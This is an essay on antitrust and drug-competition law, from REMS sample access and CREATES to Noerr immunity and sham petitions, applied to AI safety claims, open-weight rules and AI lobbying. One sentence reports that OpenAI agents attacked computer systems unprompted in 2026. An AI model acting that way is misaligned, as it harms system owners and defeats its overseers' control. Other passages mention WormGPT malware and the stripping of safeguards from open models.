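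By 2018, generic companies had asked the FDA more than 150 times for help getting samples of brand-name drugs, according to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*. The agency published a list of the drugs concerned. RAPS's *FDA begins naming firms accused of stalling* counted 31 inquiries about Celgene's products, the most for any company. Just under half of the drugs on the list had an FDA safety program (REMS) that affected distribution, and for the rest, the brand-name company could not blame such a program.

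When a drug did have such a program, the FDA could review the generic company's testing plan and tell the brand-name company by letter that a sale would not violate the program. The FDA had sent 21 of these letters, but brand-name companies could still refuse to sell.

The 2007 law said companies should not use a REMS to block generics, but the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* (2019) points out that the law gave nobody the power to enforce this. An early version of the bill would have required brand-name companies to supply samples, but Congress left this requirement out of the final law.

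Generic companies therefore tried antitrust law, which was slow and uncertain. Even a monopolist generally has no duty to sell to its competitors. Some courts make an exception only when the monopolist cuts off a company it used to deal with, and a generic company asking for its first samples has no such history. By March 2019, two cases that had not settled were more than four years old.

This helps explain why the government could win against Shkreli. Vyera had paid or persuaded outside companies not to sell to generic drug makers, so the judge could rule those agreements illegal. If Vyera had sold every tablet itself and refused to sell to generic drug makers, the case would probably have been harder to win.

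### The CREATES Act

Congress addressed the problem in December 2019 with the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act. A generic company that properly requests samples and does not get enough within 31 days can sue without proving monopoly power or bad motives. The U.S. Code's *Actions for delays of generic drugs and biosimilar biological products* caps the price at the drug's most recent wholesale list price and bars the seller from adding other conditions.

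If the drug has a REMS that restricts distribution, the generic company must first get authorization from the FDA, which has 120 days to decide. The FDA can set safety conditions, and for tests on people it requires protections comparable to those in the REMS. The brand-name company can no longer decide whether its competitor can handle the drug safely enough to receive it.

A generic company that wins its lawsuit gets the samples and its legal fees. If the brand-name company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court must also order it to pay enough to deter such delays, up to all the revenue the drug earned during the delay. Suppose a drug brings in $1 billion a year without a generic and $200 million with one. Delaying the generic by a year gains the brand-name company at most $800 million, but the payment for withholding samples that long could reach $1 billion.

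The threat appears to have worked. The FDA's *Access to Product Samples* says the agency took down its list because the Act had made it unnecessary. Cox (2024), in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, found only two lawsuits under the Act, and neither got past the first filings. He reports that the generic industry considers the problem almost gone, but notes that almost nobody publishes data on how many requests companies make or how long they wait.

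Cox, a lawyer who thinks the Act goes too far, objects that generic companies decide for themselves how much of a drug they need. He also argues that brand-name companies have few defenses, but the statute is less one-sided than he suggests. For a drug without a restrictive REMS, the brand-name company has a defense if it offers enough samples on fair terms within 14 days and the generic company does not accept within a week.

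Supporters of the safety programs had a more serious objection to an earlier bill, which would have given the FDA only 60 days to review a request and approved it automatically if the agency missed the deadline. *Don't sell out safety* warned that dangerous drugs could then reach the wrong hands. CREATES gives the agency 120 days and has no automatic approval. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA has granted 60 authorizations and denied two. This record suggests that safety rarely required a complete refusal, although generic companies might apply only when they expect to succeed.

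### Avastin and Lucentis

The European cases concern what companies said about cheaper drugs. Genentech, part of the Roche group, developed both Avastin, a cancer drug, and Lucentis, which treats eye diseases. Roche sold Avastin, and Novartis sold Lucentis under license. Many doctors used Avastin for eye diseases because it was much cheaper, although regulators had not approved it for that purpose. Roche earned royalties on Lucentis, so it had a reason to discourage this use of Avastin.

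In 2014 Italy's competition authority fined Roche and Novartis more than €90 million each after finding that they had agreed to spread safety concerns about Avastin so that doctors would switch to Lucentis. The authority considered the two drugs equivalent for treating eye diseases. It estimated that the agreement cost the Italian health service about €45 million extra in 2012 alone.

The companies appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how to interpret the law. According to the court's *The agreement between the pharmaceutical groups Roche and Novartis* (2018), an agreement between competitors to spread misleading safety information restricts competition "by object", as some pay-for-delay agreements do. The information is misleading if it is meant to confuse regulators and to make the public more worried about a risk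 that scientists are still unsure of. The court let the Italian judges decide whether the companies had done this, and the judges upheld the fines in 2019.

Avastin raised real safety questions because it had to be repackaged into small doses for the eye. The European ruling bars two companies from jointly using that uncertainty to frighten people away from a competing product, though it doesn't stop a company from raising such questions.

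Judges can find that distinction hard to make. France's competition authority fined Roche, Genentech and Novartis €444 million in 2020 over the same drugs, but the Paris appeals court overturned the decision in February 2023. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025) partly quashed that ruling.

### Durogesic

Janssen-Cilag, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold Durogesic, a skin patch that releases the strong painkiller fentanyl. In October 2007 the European Commission approved a generic version from the German company Ratiopharm and gave EU countries 30 days to comply. France's health agency had no legal power to reach a different conclusion.

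Janssen-Cilag nevertheless wrote to the agency repeatedly and suggested that it did. According to France's competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2017), the company questioned whether the generic worked in the same way, although tests had already shown that it did. It also warned that switching could harm children and elderly patients. The agency at first refused to recognize the patches as generics, and recognized them only at the end of 2008.

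Janssen-Cilag caused only part of that delay. The 30-day deadline had passed months before the company's first letter, which the Autorité de la concurrence dates to March 25, 2008. The authority blamed the company for a delay of several months.

When the French agency finally recognized the generics, it added a warning that doctors should monitor children, elderly patients and people with a fever when switching them from any fentanyl patch to another. Janssen-Cilag then used the warning in its marketing. It told doctors and pharmacists not to switch patches during treatment, without saying which patients were at risk or that monitoring could deal with the problem. It also emphasized the danger of switching from Durogesic to a generic, although the warning applied equally to switching in the other direction.

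Janssen trained 300 sales representatives, whom it called "commandos", and put a screensaver with the warning on 12,000 doctors' computers. In its own survey, 83% of pharmacists remembered the risks of switching. The competition authority fined Janssen and Johnson & Johnson €25 million in 2017, eight years after the campaign ended. France's highest court upheld the result in 2022, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *French Supreme Court rejects appeal and upholds competition law decision against Janssen* (2022).

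Some of the company's statements were accurate. The generic patches did differ in size and fentanyl content, but these differences did not affect how well they worked. A campaign can therefore mislead people with true facts.

### Copaxone

The European Commission imposed the largest fine on October 31, 2024, ordering Teva to pay €462.6 million over Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug. EU Reporter's *Commission fines Teva €462.6 million over misuse of the patent system* reprints the announcement. The Commission found that Teva had spread misleading information about a competing drug to doctors and to the officials who decide prices and reimbursement, even though health authorities had approved that drug as safe and effective.

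The fine also covers a separate patent scheme, so the total does not show how much Teva would have been fined for the misleading campaign alone. Teva had split patents off from an earlier application and withdrawn them when they seemed likely to fail, which forced competitors to restart their challenges.

Daily Sabah's *EU slaps Israeli generic drugmaker Teva with 500M antitrust fine* reports that other versions of the drug may have been up to 80% cheaper and that Teva disagreed with the Commission's legal theories. McDermott Will & Schulte's *European Commission Fines Teva €462.6 Million* (2025) describes the decision as only the Commission's second about disparaging a competing medicine. Stibbe's *If you have nothing nice to say…Teva fined heavily for abusive conduct* notes that the Commission relied partly on documents from Teva's in-house lawyers. EU law does not keep communications with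 in-house lawyers confidential.

### How to test a safety claim

The French authority compared Janssen-Cilag's claims with the evidence and found that they did not hold up. European regulators had already decided that the generic patch was equivalent, and the company gave them no reason to reconsider. Outsiders can ask whether the evidence for any safety claim supports both the individual facts and the conclusion the company wants people to draw from them.

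It also helps to ask whether the company applies the claim to itself. If changing patches was dangerous, changing from a generic to Janssen-Cilag's Durogesic was dangerous too, but the company did not campaign against that.

Even a well-supported safety claim may not justify everything a company does in response if a narrower measure would deal with the danger and leave more room for competition. Thalidomide is dangerous enough to need strict controls, but a generic company could test it under those controls without Celgene deciding who was allowed to buy it.

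These questions are harder to answer for AI. In each of the European cases, the authority could compare the company's statements with medical regulators' decisions or with an established scientific debate about a particular drug. No agency certifies that a cheap AI model is as safe as an expensive one. The Durogesic and Copaxone decisions also concerned dominant companies, and the Avastin case concerned an agreement between two companies. An AI company that exaggerates how dangerous a competitor is, acting on its own and without a dominant position, would probably not break the same rules.

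### Restrictions on open-weight models

The safety argument for restricting open-weight models starts from the fact that publication is permanent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix faults. After it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

Criminals have already used open models. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites WormGPT, which was built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and convincing scam emails. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against restrictions, reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to remove the safety controls from GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

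The effect on competition could be large. R Street says that GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. If a law made such models unavailable, a business that now pays $20,000 a year for GLM might have to pay $100,000 for a closed model that is barely better. The cost of the reporting duties in current American laws has a much smaller effect.

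A law can have this effect without mentioning open-weight models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to monitor their models and meet other obligations after release. Nobel and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met these requirements, because they lose control of the copies. Developers of closed models, though, could have complied by spending money.

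The evidence that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get such rules is weaker. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argued in *The Fight for Open Source in Generative AI* (Network Law Review, early 2024) that incumbents were trying to make open models look bad. He quoted an OpenAI co-founder's prediction that it would eventually be easy to cause great harm with them. He also criticized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for proposing licenses for powerful models. Schrepel thought open-source developers would struggle to get these licenses. He predicted that the attacks on open models would increase, but he relied on an unnamed insider for this.

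The OpenAI co-founder's statement was a prediction about future models, and cases like WormGPT have made it more credible. Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI may have been on the wrong side of history about open models, and the company released one that August. This fits poorly with the idea of a steady campaign against openness, but it doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company could publish a weaker model and still want the law to stop others from publishing a strong one.

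Some of the best-documented incidents also involve closed models. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked computer systems without being told to. These attacks give OpenAI good reason to want safety rules, but they are evidence for rules about what a model can do, whoever runs it. A company that cited them only to argue against open weights would repeat Janssen-Cilag's mistake of applying a general warning to its competitor alone.

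A narrower law could require developers to test a model for specific dangers before publishing it, and restrict publication only if the model fails. The comparison with CREATES is limited because the FDA can let a laboratory have a few thousand thalidomide pills under strict conditions, whereas anyone with enough computing power can use published weights. If a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, no release conditions would be strict enough and it would make sense not to publish it, but that reasoning does not extend to every open-weight model.

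Restricting American open-weight models would also do less for safety if similar Chinese models remained available. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average. A ban could therefore remove a domestic competitor while delaying the danger by only a few months. The delay could be longer if China also restricted its models, which R Street says Beijing seems to be considering.

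### Releasing a model only to chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave access only to a small number of organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software. It could also combine several flaws into an attack without human help. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to have time to fix it before attackers could use a similar model.

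Glasswing resembles Vyera's closed distribution on the surface, since the seller decides who may buy. A security company left out of Glasswing might lose customers to one that Anthropic let in, and outside researchers without access cannot check the model. These effects are plausible, but R Street doesn't identify a company that lost business this way.

Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos differ considerably from Vyera's limits on Daraprim. Closed distribution normally reduces sales, and Vyera accepted that because it kept generics away and the price high. Anthropic also gave up revenue, but it didn't block anyone's entry, because a rival AI developer doesn't need samples of Mythos to get its own model approved. Anthropic might still have gained publicity or stronger relationships with large customers. But it later widened access, which a company trying to keep competitors out would have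 had less reason to do. That decision fits Anthropic's explanation that defenders needed a head start.

R Street argues that the restriction accomplished little. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also reported that its system matched Mythos and Fable.

The result from Vidoc and Aisle is weaker than it looks because they examined the same software after Anthropic had announced that it contained serious flaws, and flaws are easier to find when you know roughly where to look. Their result also complicates R Street's wider argument. If free models can find the same flaws as Mythos, limiting access to Mythos gives less protection, but open-weight models are also more dangerous than their supporters might like. R Street answers that people defending software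 can use these models too. That is true, but someone still has to repair each flaw before an attacker uses it.

The design of a limited release affects competition more than the decision to have one. Anthropic chose its partners itself, much as a brand-name drug company could once choose who received samples. Under a less restrictive program, the company could publish its conditions, let any qualified defender apply, set an end date, and allow an outside body to review refusals. The FDA handles a similar task for dangerous drugs and has almost always found conditions under which a competitor could have them.

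### Bans on training from a model's outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. Nobel and colleagues describe DeepSeek's models as rivaling the Western systems they were built on and costing much less.

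The safety argument against distillation is that a copy may acquire the original model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A developer might spend months teaching a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, and a competitor could then train its own model on the programming answers and leave out the refusals. The danger is real in principle, but it is harder to find evidence that distillation, rather than a general lack of safety training, has made a particular model dangerous.

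A contract ban on copying also has a commercial rationale. Fewer companies would spend $1 billion on a model if a competitor could copy it for $50 million. Patents address the same problem, but unlike a contract ban, they expire after 20 years and require the owner to publish the invention.

The wording of these bans suggests that their main purpose is to limit competition. They apply to models that compete with the company's own, however safe those models are. A ban written for safety would prohibit anyone from training a model without adequate safeguards and allow careful competitors to proceed. The developers also trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. They can argue that reading text is different from copying a competitor's product, but safety doesn't explain why one should be allowed and the other banned.

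That doesn't make the bans illegal. A company generally has no duty to help its competitors, and a rival can still train a model from scratch, though at greater cost. Hatch-Waxman lets generic companies rely on the original maker's trials, and CREATES makes the original maker sell them samples. But no comparable American law gives an AI developer a right to learn from a competitor's model.

The bans also don't seem to have kept competitors far behind, given the three-month average gap. They may be hard to enforce, or competitors may depend on distillation less than the leading companies fear. A Chinese developer with no American business can break an American contract with little risk, so the bans probably restrain a start-up in California more than they restrain DeepSeek.

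### When a true claim benefits the company that makes it

Joe Lonsdale, an investor who owns part of Anthropic, called safety "a real thing" in September 2026 but warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). His criticism is somewhat more credible because rules that entrenched Anthropic would presumably make his shares more valuable. But he is not neutral, because he also invests in other technology companies that could lose from such rules.

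Thalidomide may be the best comparison for AI in this respect. Celgene was right that the drug could cause terrible harm, and the controls on it protected patients, but they also gave Celgene a reason to refuse samples to its competitors. Congress kept the controls and let the FDA decide whether a competitor's precautions were good enough. It also set a deadline and made unjustified delay expensive.

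An AI law could treat a true but profitable safety claim the same way. If frontier developers are right that some models are too dangerous to publish, a public body could decide which ones, using tests it also applies to closed models. The developers would still benefit whenever a competitor's model failed, but they would no longer choose the tests, and their own models could fail them too.

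## When antitrust law can reach lobbying and petitions

A public body would need legal authority to decide which AI models are too dangerous to publish, and AI companies would be among those asking for a law to grant it. Some might want the law mainly because it would hurt a competitor. In the United States, petitioning immunity generally protects companies from antitrust liability for asking, even if that is their motive. They can lose this immunity if they misuse a legal procedure, and it doesn't cover actions they take themselves to exclude a competitor.

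### Why a campaign to hurt competitors is legal

The immunity comes from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.*, a 1961 U.S. Supreme Court case. By the 1950s, railroads in the eastern United States were losing long-distance freight business to trucks. According to the Court's opinion, 24 of them used a public relations firm to campaign on truck weight limits and taxes. They persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Forty-one trucking companies and their trade association sued.

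The firm misled the public by writing material that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The trial judge found that the campaign took "a dramatic fragment of truth" and repeated it until it became false, and that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. The railroads replied that they were warning the public about damaged roads and dangerous driving.

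The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads and held that their motive didn't matter. Legislators can represent people only if people are free to say what they want, and people often want laws that benefit themselves. The justices also would not assume that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to restrict the constitutional right to petition the government. If a law that results from lobbying harms competition, the government has caused the harm, but the Sherman Act applies to private conduct. Even the trial judge, who ruled against the railroads, had refused to compensate the truckers for business they lost because of the veto.

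In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the same rule to a mineworkers' union and large coal companies. They had asked the Secretary of Labor to require companies selling coal to a federal power producer to pay a minimum wage that small mines would struggle to afford. The request was legal whatever its purpose. But the Court did not protect an alleged private agreement with the same goal, in which the union promised the large companies that it would impose the same wages on the small ones.

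### When a lawsuit is a sham

*Noerr* left an exception for petitions that are a "mere sham" to hide direct interference with a competitor's business. In what the Supreme Court later called a classic example, a company files frivolous objections to a competitor's license application to make the competitor spend time and money answering them, without expecting to win.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), set out a two-step test for when antitrust law can reach a lawsuit. Film studios had sued a hotel operator for renting videodiscs to its guests, and lost. The operator said that the studios had never cared about winning. A court first asks whether any reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win. It considers motive only if the answer is no, and then asks whether the company was using the legal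 process itself, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor. The copyright question was unsettled when the studios sued, so their motive was irrelevant.

The order of the steps makes a large difference. Suppose emails show that an AI developer sued a start-up only to use up its money. If the developer's lawyers had a plausible argument, the emails would not make the suit a sham. This order protects companies with honest but uncertain claims from the threat of triple damages. It also lets a rich company file weak cases that a small one can't afford to fight.

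### One patent, two lawsuits

Lawsuits over AndroGel, the testosterone gel from the *Actavis* case, show how small the difference between a protected lawsuit and a sham can be. In 2011 the patent's owners, including the business that later became AbbVie, sued Teva and Perrigo over their planned versions of the gel. The FTC called both suits shams, and the Third Circuit agreed about one of them in *Federal Trade Commission v. AbbVie Inc.* (2020).

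A testosterone gel needs an ingredient that helps the hormone through the skin. AndroGel's makers first tried to patent the use of any of the tens of millions of such ingredients, but the patent examiner refused. In October 2001 they narrowed the claim to 24 ingredients, and in December to one. Teva's gel used an ingredient that was never among the 24, while Perrigo's used one of those dropped in December.

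A patent can cover a close substitute for what it describes, but the owner usually can't reclaim something it gave up to get the patent. An exception applies if the owner's reason for giving it up had little to do with the substitute. AbbVie could argue that it made the October change to avoid an older gel containing oleic acid, not because of Teva's ingredient. The FTC had a good reply, but the judges thought a reasonable company could still have hoped to win, so the suit against Teva was protected. The argument could not work against Perrigo. The October change had already excluded oleic acid, so the December change must have had another purpose.

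The FTC also had to prove why the owners sued Perrigo. Their lawyers' advice was confidential, so the trial judge inferred the motive from two facts. The lawyers who decided to sue were too experienced to think they could win, and they knew how much money a delay would protect. The Third Circuit accepted this inference, partly because a patent suit against a generic can trigger a delay of up to 30 months whatever its merits. For example, if a lawsuit costs $10 million and each year of delay protects $100 million in profit, a 30-month delay protects $250 million even if the company has no chance of winning.

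The FTC still got no remedy for this part of its case. The trial judge had ordered the companies to give up $448 million in profits, but the appeals court reversed the order because the FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions but not repayment. The appeals court also upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. The Supreme Court read section 13(b) the same way in another case in 2021. Private buyers don't depend on that section and can still seek triple damages.

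An earlier part of the dispute is closer to the debate about AI. In 2009 the FDA learned that patients were accidentally transferring testosterone gel to children through skin contact. Abbott, which owned AndroGel at the time, asked the agency to make Perrigo file a fuller application and study whether its ingredient made these transfers more likely. Abbott also asked that Perrigo send new notices about the patent, which would give the owners another 45 days to decide whether to sue. The FDA agreed to the main requests. A petition about a real danger to children therefore gave the owners another chance to file a lawsuit that judges later called a sham. The petition had at least some merit, and the trial judge did not count it as evidence of bad faith.

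### When a company files again and again

Some campaigns harm competitors through the number of filings. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered allegations that a group of trucking companies had agreed to oppose almost every application their competitors made for operating rights, "with or without probable cause". The companies allegedly paid for this opposition through monthly contributions in proportion to their income, and made sure their competitors knew about it.

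The Court said that one baseless claim may go unnoticed, but "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" can show that a company is abusing the process. It sent the case to trial. Two justices agreed only with that result and accused the majority of retreating from *Noerr*.

The later two-step test dealt with a single lawsuit, so appeals courts have had to decide how to treat a series. Some ask whether a company filed as a matter of policy, without regard to merit, in order to harm a competitor. In a 1994 case, a federal appeals court found no such policy because the defendants had won 15 of 29 actions. By that standard, a developer that opposed 20 competitors' licenses and won once would probably lose protection, even if a few of its other objections were arguable. But in 2017 another appeals court upheld protection for a long series of filings that were not individually baseless. The Third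 Circuit generally applies the series test, but not to patent suits against generics, because Hatch-Waxman rewards brand-name companies for suing quickly.

*FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (Tyler 2020) describes how the FTC tried to use the more flexible test against ViroPharma, which later became part of Shire. ViroPharma sold Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. No patent protected the drug, which brought in all of the company's net revenue until 2009. In early 2006 the FDA told a generic drug company that it could show its capsules were equivalent to Vancocin with a laboratory test of how they dissolved. ViroPharma wanted the agency to require much more expensive clinical studies. The FDA had approved Vancocin's own capsules without such studies because it already knew that the liquid form worked.

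Over six years ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits, all of which it withdrew or lost. According to the FTC, it never supplied clinical data and continued after 16 experts had unanimously rejected its claims. ViroPharma also knew, according to the FTC's case summary, that the FDA's practice was to resolve a petition before approving a generic. In April 2012 the FDA rejected the petition as unsupported and approved three generics. Within months Vancocin had lost 70% of its sales.

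The FTC sued in February 2017, nearly five years after ViroPharma stopped its filings in 2012, and lost without a ruling on whether they were shams. Section 13(b) lets the FTC go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. ViroPharma was no longer making the filings and had sold the drug. The FTC said the company could do the same with another product, but the judges found this far too vague.

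Tyler thinks the decision may leave the FTC with only its slower internal procedure. To sue in time, the FTC would have to show that a petition was a sham before the FDA had ruled on it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), which supported the company in court, called this the FTC's first case against a drug company based only on its submissions to the FDA. The case also left open whether a court would treat the filings, which included amendments to a single petition, as a series or as one long argument.

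Congress has made petitions less effective at delaying generic drugs. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can delay a generic's approval because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health, and it can reject petitions that raise no valid issue and were filed mainly to cause delay. The FDA can apply these rules without anyone having to prove an antitrust case, and an AI licensing law could include the same rules from the start.

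### False information and automatic barriers

A company can also get an exclusive right by lying. In *Walker Process* (1965), a company had sworn to the patent office that it knew of no public use of its invention more than a year before it applied. A competitor alleged that the company had itself taken part in such a use. The Supreme Court ruled that enforcing a patent obtained by deliberate fraud can violate the Sherman Act. An honest mistake is a complete defense, and the competitor must also show that the patent gave its owner power over a market.

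A company needs less deception to delay a competitor through the FDA's Orange Book, where a listed patent can bring an automatic 30-month delay in approving a generic drug. The Federal Circuit notes in *Teva Branded Pharmaceutical Products R&D v. Amneal Pharmaceuticals of New York* (2024) that the FDA doesn't check whether a patent belongs in the book, because the agency says it lacks the expertise.

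Teva had listed nine unexpired patents for its ProAir HFA asthma inhaler. Amneal, which wanted to sell a generic, objected to five that covered parts of the device, such as the dose counter. Those five would expire between 2028 and 2032, more than two decades after the FDA approved the inhaler in 2004. The court ordered Teva to remove them. Cooley's *Teva v. Amneal Ruling Interprets Orange Book Listing Statute* (2025) quotes the rule that a listed patent "must claim at least the active ingredient".

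Amneal could ask for this only because Congress created a counterclaim in 2003 that a generic company can use only after the brand-name company sues it. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Decides Case Involving Orange Book Listing of Device Patents* reports that Amneal also claimed Teva had broken antitrust law, but the court did not decide that claim on appeal.

Petitioning immunity may offer little protection to a company that wrongly lists a patent with the FDA. In 2002 a federal judge ruled that listing a patent was not petitioning, because the FDA publishes the listing without making a decision. In 2020 a federal appeals court let buyers of the insulin Lantus sue over a listed patent on part of an injector pen. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had listed the patent reasonably and in good faith.

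The FTC has challenged these listings since 2023 through the FDA's dispute procedure. In May 2025, after the Teva ruling, it renewed its challenges to more than 200 of them. The FDA passes each complaint to the company, which can keep the patent listed, so the FTC may still have to sue.

### Europe's stricter rule

European law puts more responsibility on a dominant company that deals with a public authority. AstraZeneca wanted extra years of protection for its ulcer drug Losec, and in some countries it qualified only if the drug's first authorization in the European Community came after a certain date. France had authorized the drug in April 1987, but the company gave patent offices a March 1988 date, which was when Luxembourg published the drug's price, and did not explain its source.

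AstraZeneca argued that the law was unclear and that its reading was defensible. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that the company should have disclosed the facts and let the authorities decide. It upheld the finding that AstraZeneca had abused its dominant position, along with a fine of €52.5 million. The fine also covered the company's withdrawal of its authorizations for Losec capsules, which made it harder for generic companies to rely on those authorizations.

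An American court applying the two-step test would first ask whether AstraZeneca's reading was arguable, and might stop there if it was. The European judges were more concerned with what the company had hidden. They allowed for mistakes by dominant companies but did not require proof of fraud. In its Durogesic decision, France later punished a similar attempt to mislead an agency about a generic. Neither case involved lobbying for a new law.

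### When companies do the excluding themselves

The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that petitioning immunity covers requests to the government but not to a private standards body, even if states usually copy its rules. A private fire protection association published an electrical code that many states adopted, and it was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would compete with steel ones. The steel companies paid for 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

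The jury found that the steel company on trial had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still held the company liable for subverting the association's process and awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million before tripling. The award covered sales lost because buyers followed the code, but not sales lost because states had made the code law.

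Antitrust law can also reach a private agreement whose members want something from the government. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. agreed to refuse new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in 1990, even though it was willing to assume that the lawyers' old pay was too low and that the raise had improved legal representation. In *Noerr*, the harm to competition would have come from the law that the railroads wanted, whereas the lawyers restricted competition themselves to get a law passed.

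### Testimony for a licensing law

The head of a large AI company could tell Congress that training a frontier model should require a license, knowing that most start-ups could not afford one. *Noerr* would protect the testimony even if the company's employees celebrated the effect on start-ups in internal emails. It would also protect several companies that agreed on a message and funded the campaign together.

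A company that exaggerates while lobbying probably keeps its protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court has said that antitrust law condones misrepresentation "in the political arena", although lying to Congress can be a crime under other laws. A start-up that the license drove out of business would have no antitrust claim for its losses and would have to persuade legislators to change the law.

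The companies could face antitrust liability if they also made a private agreement, such as one to stop selling computing power to unlicensed developers before any law required it. A court could judge that agreement separately from their lobbying, as the Supreme Court did with the wage agreement in *Pennington*.

### A misleading filing about a competitor's model

Suppose the law passes, and a large developer opposes a start-up's license with test results it knows to be false. The sham test fits this case badly, because a typical sham petitioner doesn't expect to win and wants only the delay, while this developer hopes the false results will persuade the agency.

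In *California Motor Transport*, the Supreme Court said that misrepresentations lose their protection when a company makes them to a court, or to an agency that is deciding a case as a court would. The 1993 decision left open how far this goes, and appeals courts disagree about how central the lie must be. The start-up would have its best chance if the agency's decision depended on the false results. Its claim would be much weaker if the developer had put those results in a public comment on a general rule, because writing rules is closer to legislation. A filing that blocked the start-up automatically, as an Orange Book listing can delay a generic, might get no protection.

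Losing immunity doesn't by itself make the developer liable. If the developer acted alone, the start-up would normally have to show that the developer had monopoly power or something close to it, which would be difficult while several companies compete for the lead. Two developers that agreed to file the false results together would be easier to sue, because the start-up wouldn't have to show monopoly power to prove an illegal agreement. A European authority would also need to find either dominance or an agreement, but the deception itself would be easier to punish under *AstraZeneca*.

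A developer that overstates its own safety in a report required by a current American AI law, such as New York's, might break that law, but the overstatement wouldn't keep competitors out of the market.

### A private standard that excludes a competitor

The joint standards body that leading AI companies have discussed could test models and publish the results. It might refuse to certify any open-weight model, and cloud companies might then stop hosting models without a certificate. *Allied Tube* suggests that petitioning immunity would not protect the body's members from antitrust claims over the resulting harm, even if they sincerely thought open weights were dangerous.

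If a developer lost $30 million in profit because cloud companies followed the standard, it could seek $90 million in treble damages. If it lost another $50 million after a state wrote the standard into law, it probably could not recover the $50 million, because the state would have caused that loss. The two losses would be difficult to separate, since some customers would drop an uncertified model because they expected the law.

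The standard would not be illegal just because it lacked immunity. A court would normally apply the rule of reason and look at how the standards body reached its decision. A published test that both open-weight and closed models could fail would be much easier to defend than a vote by companies that sell only closed models. Courts have little guidance on a standard that nobody can yet test for reliably. They would have to decide how uncertain a danger can be and still justify excluding a competitor.

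### A pact made outside government

Petitioning immunity does not cover an agreement among AI developers to release models more slowly, and *Buist v. Anthropic* is an early attempt to sue over such an agreement. The companies would also risk antitrust liability if they jointly stopped releasing models until Congress passed a safety law, because that would resemble the lawyers' boycott in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*.

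The line is less clear when the same companies draft a law. They can discuss how long a wait to propose and agree to ask Congress for 90 days before each release. If they all begin observing the 90-day wait when Congress has not yet voted, a plaintiff could argue that the proposal had become a private agreement. Each company could reply that it had decided independently to wait.

Their lobbying could then be used against them, but only as evidence. *Pennington* barred the small mines from winning damages for the request to the Secretary of Labor, but allowed a judge to admit such a request as evidence of a private agreement's purpose. A jury deciding whether two developers had also agreed to delay their models could therefore see messages in which they planned their testimony.

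## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

Petitioning immunity lets companies ask for almost any rule they like, so legislators and voters, rather than courts, will usually have to judge the requests. So far, the largest political network funded by the AI industry has sought lighter regulation, Anthropic has mostly asked for stricter rules, and OpenAI has asked for both.

### Altman's licensing proposal and the EU AI Act

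In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability. A new agency would issue the licenses and could withdraw them from companies that broke its safety rules. Altman added that the system should not hold back small companies or open-source developers, but many critics saw the proposal as an incumbent's request for a barrier to entry.

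In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's draft AI Act, TIME reported the following month. In 2022 OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not by itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have brought much heavier duties. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, though he took this back within days.

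OpenAI could hold both positions because the licenses would have applied to future models under a law that nobody had written, while the European duties could have applied to a product it was already selling. A company risks little by supporting a distant rule, so the lobbying is probably better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than the testimony is. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues say that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

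Policy experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. Cédric O, a former French digital minister involved in founding the French start-up Mistral, helped the company by lobbying for a provision that would have exempted it. In this case, a new challenger was asking for weaker rules.

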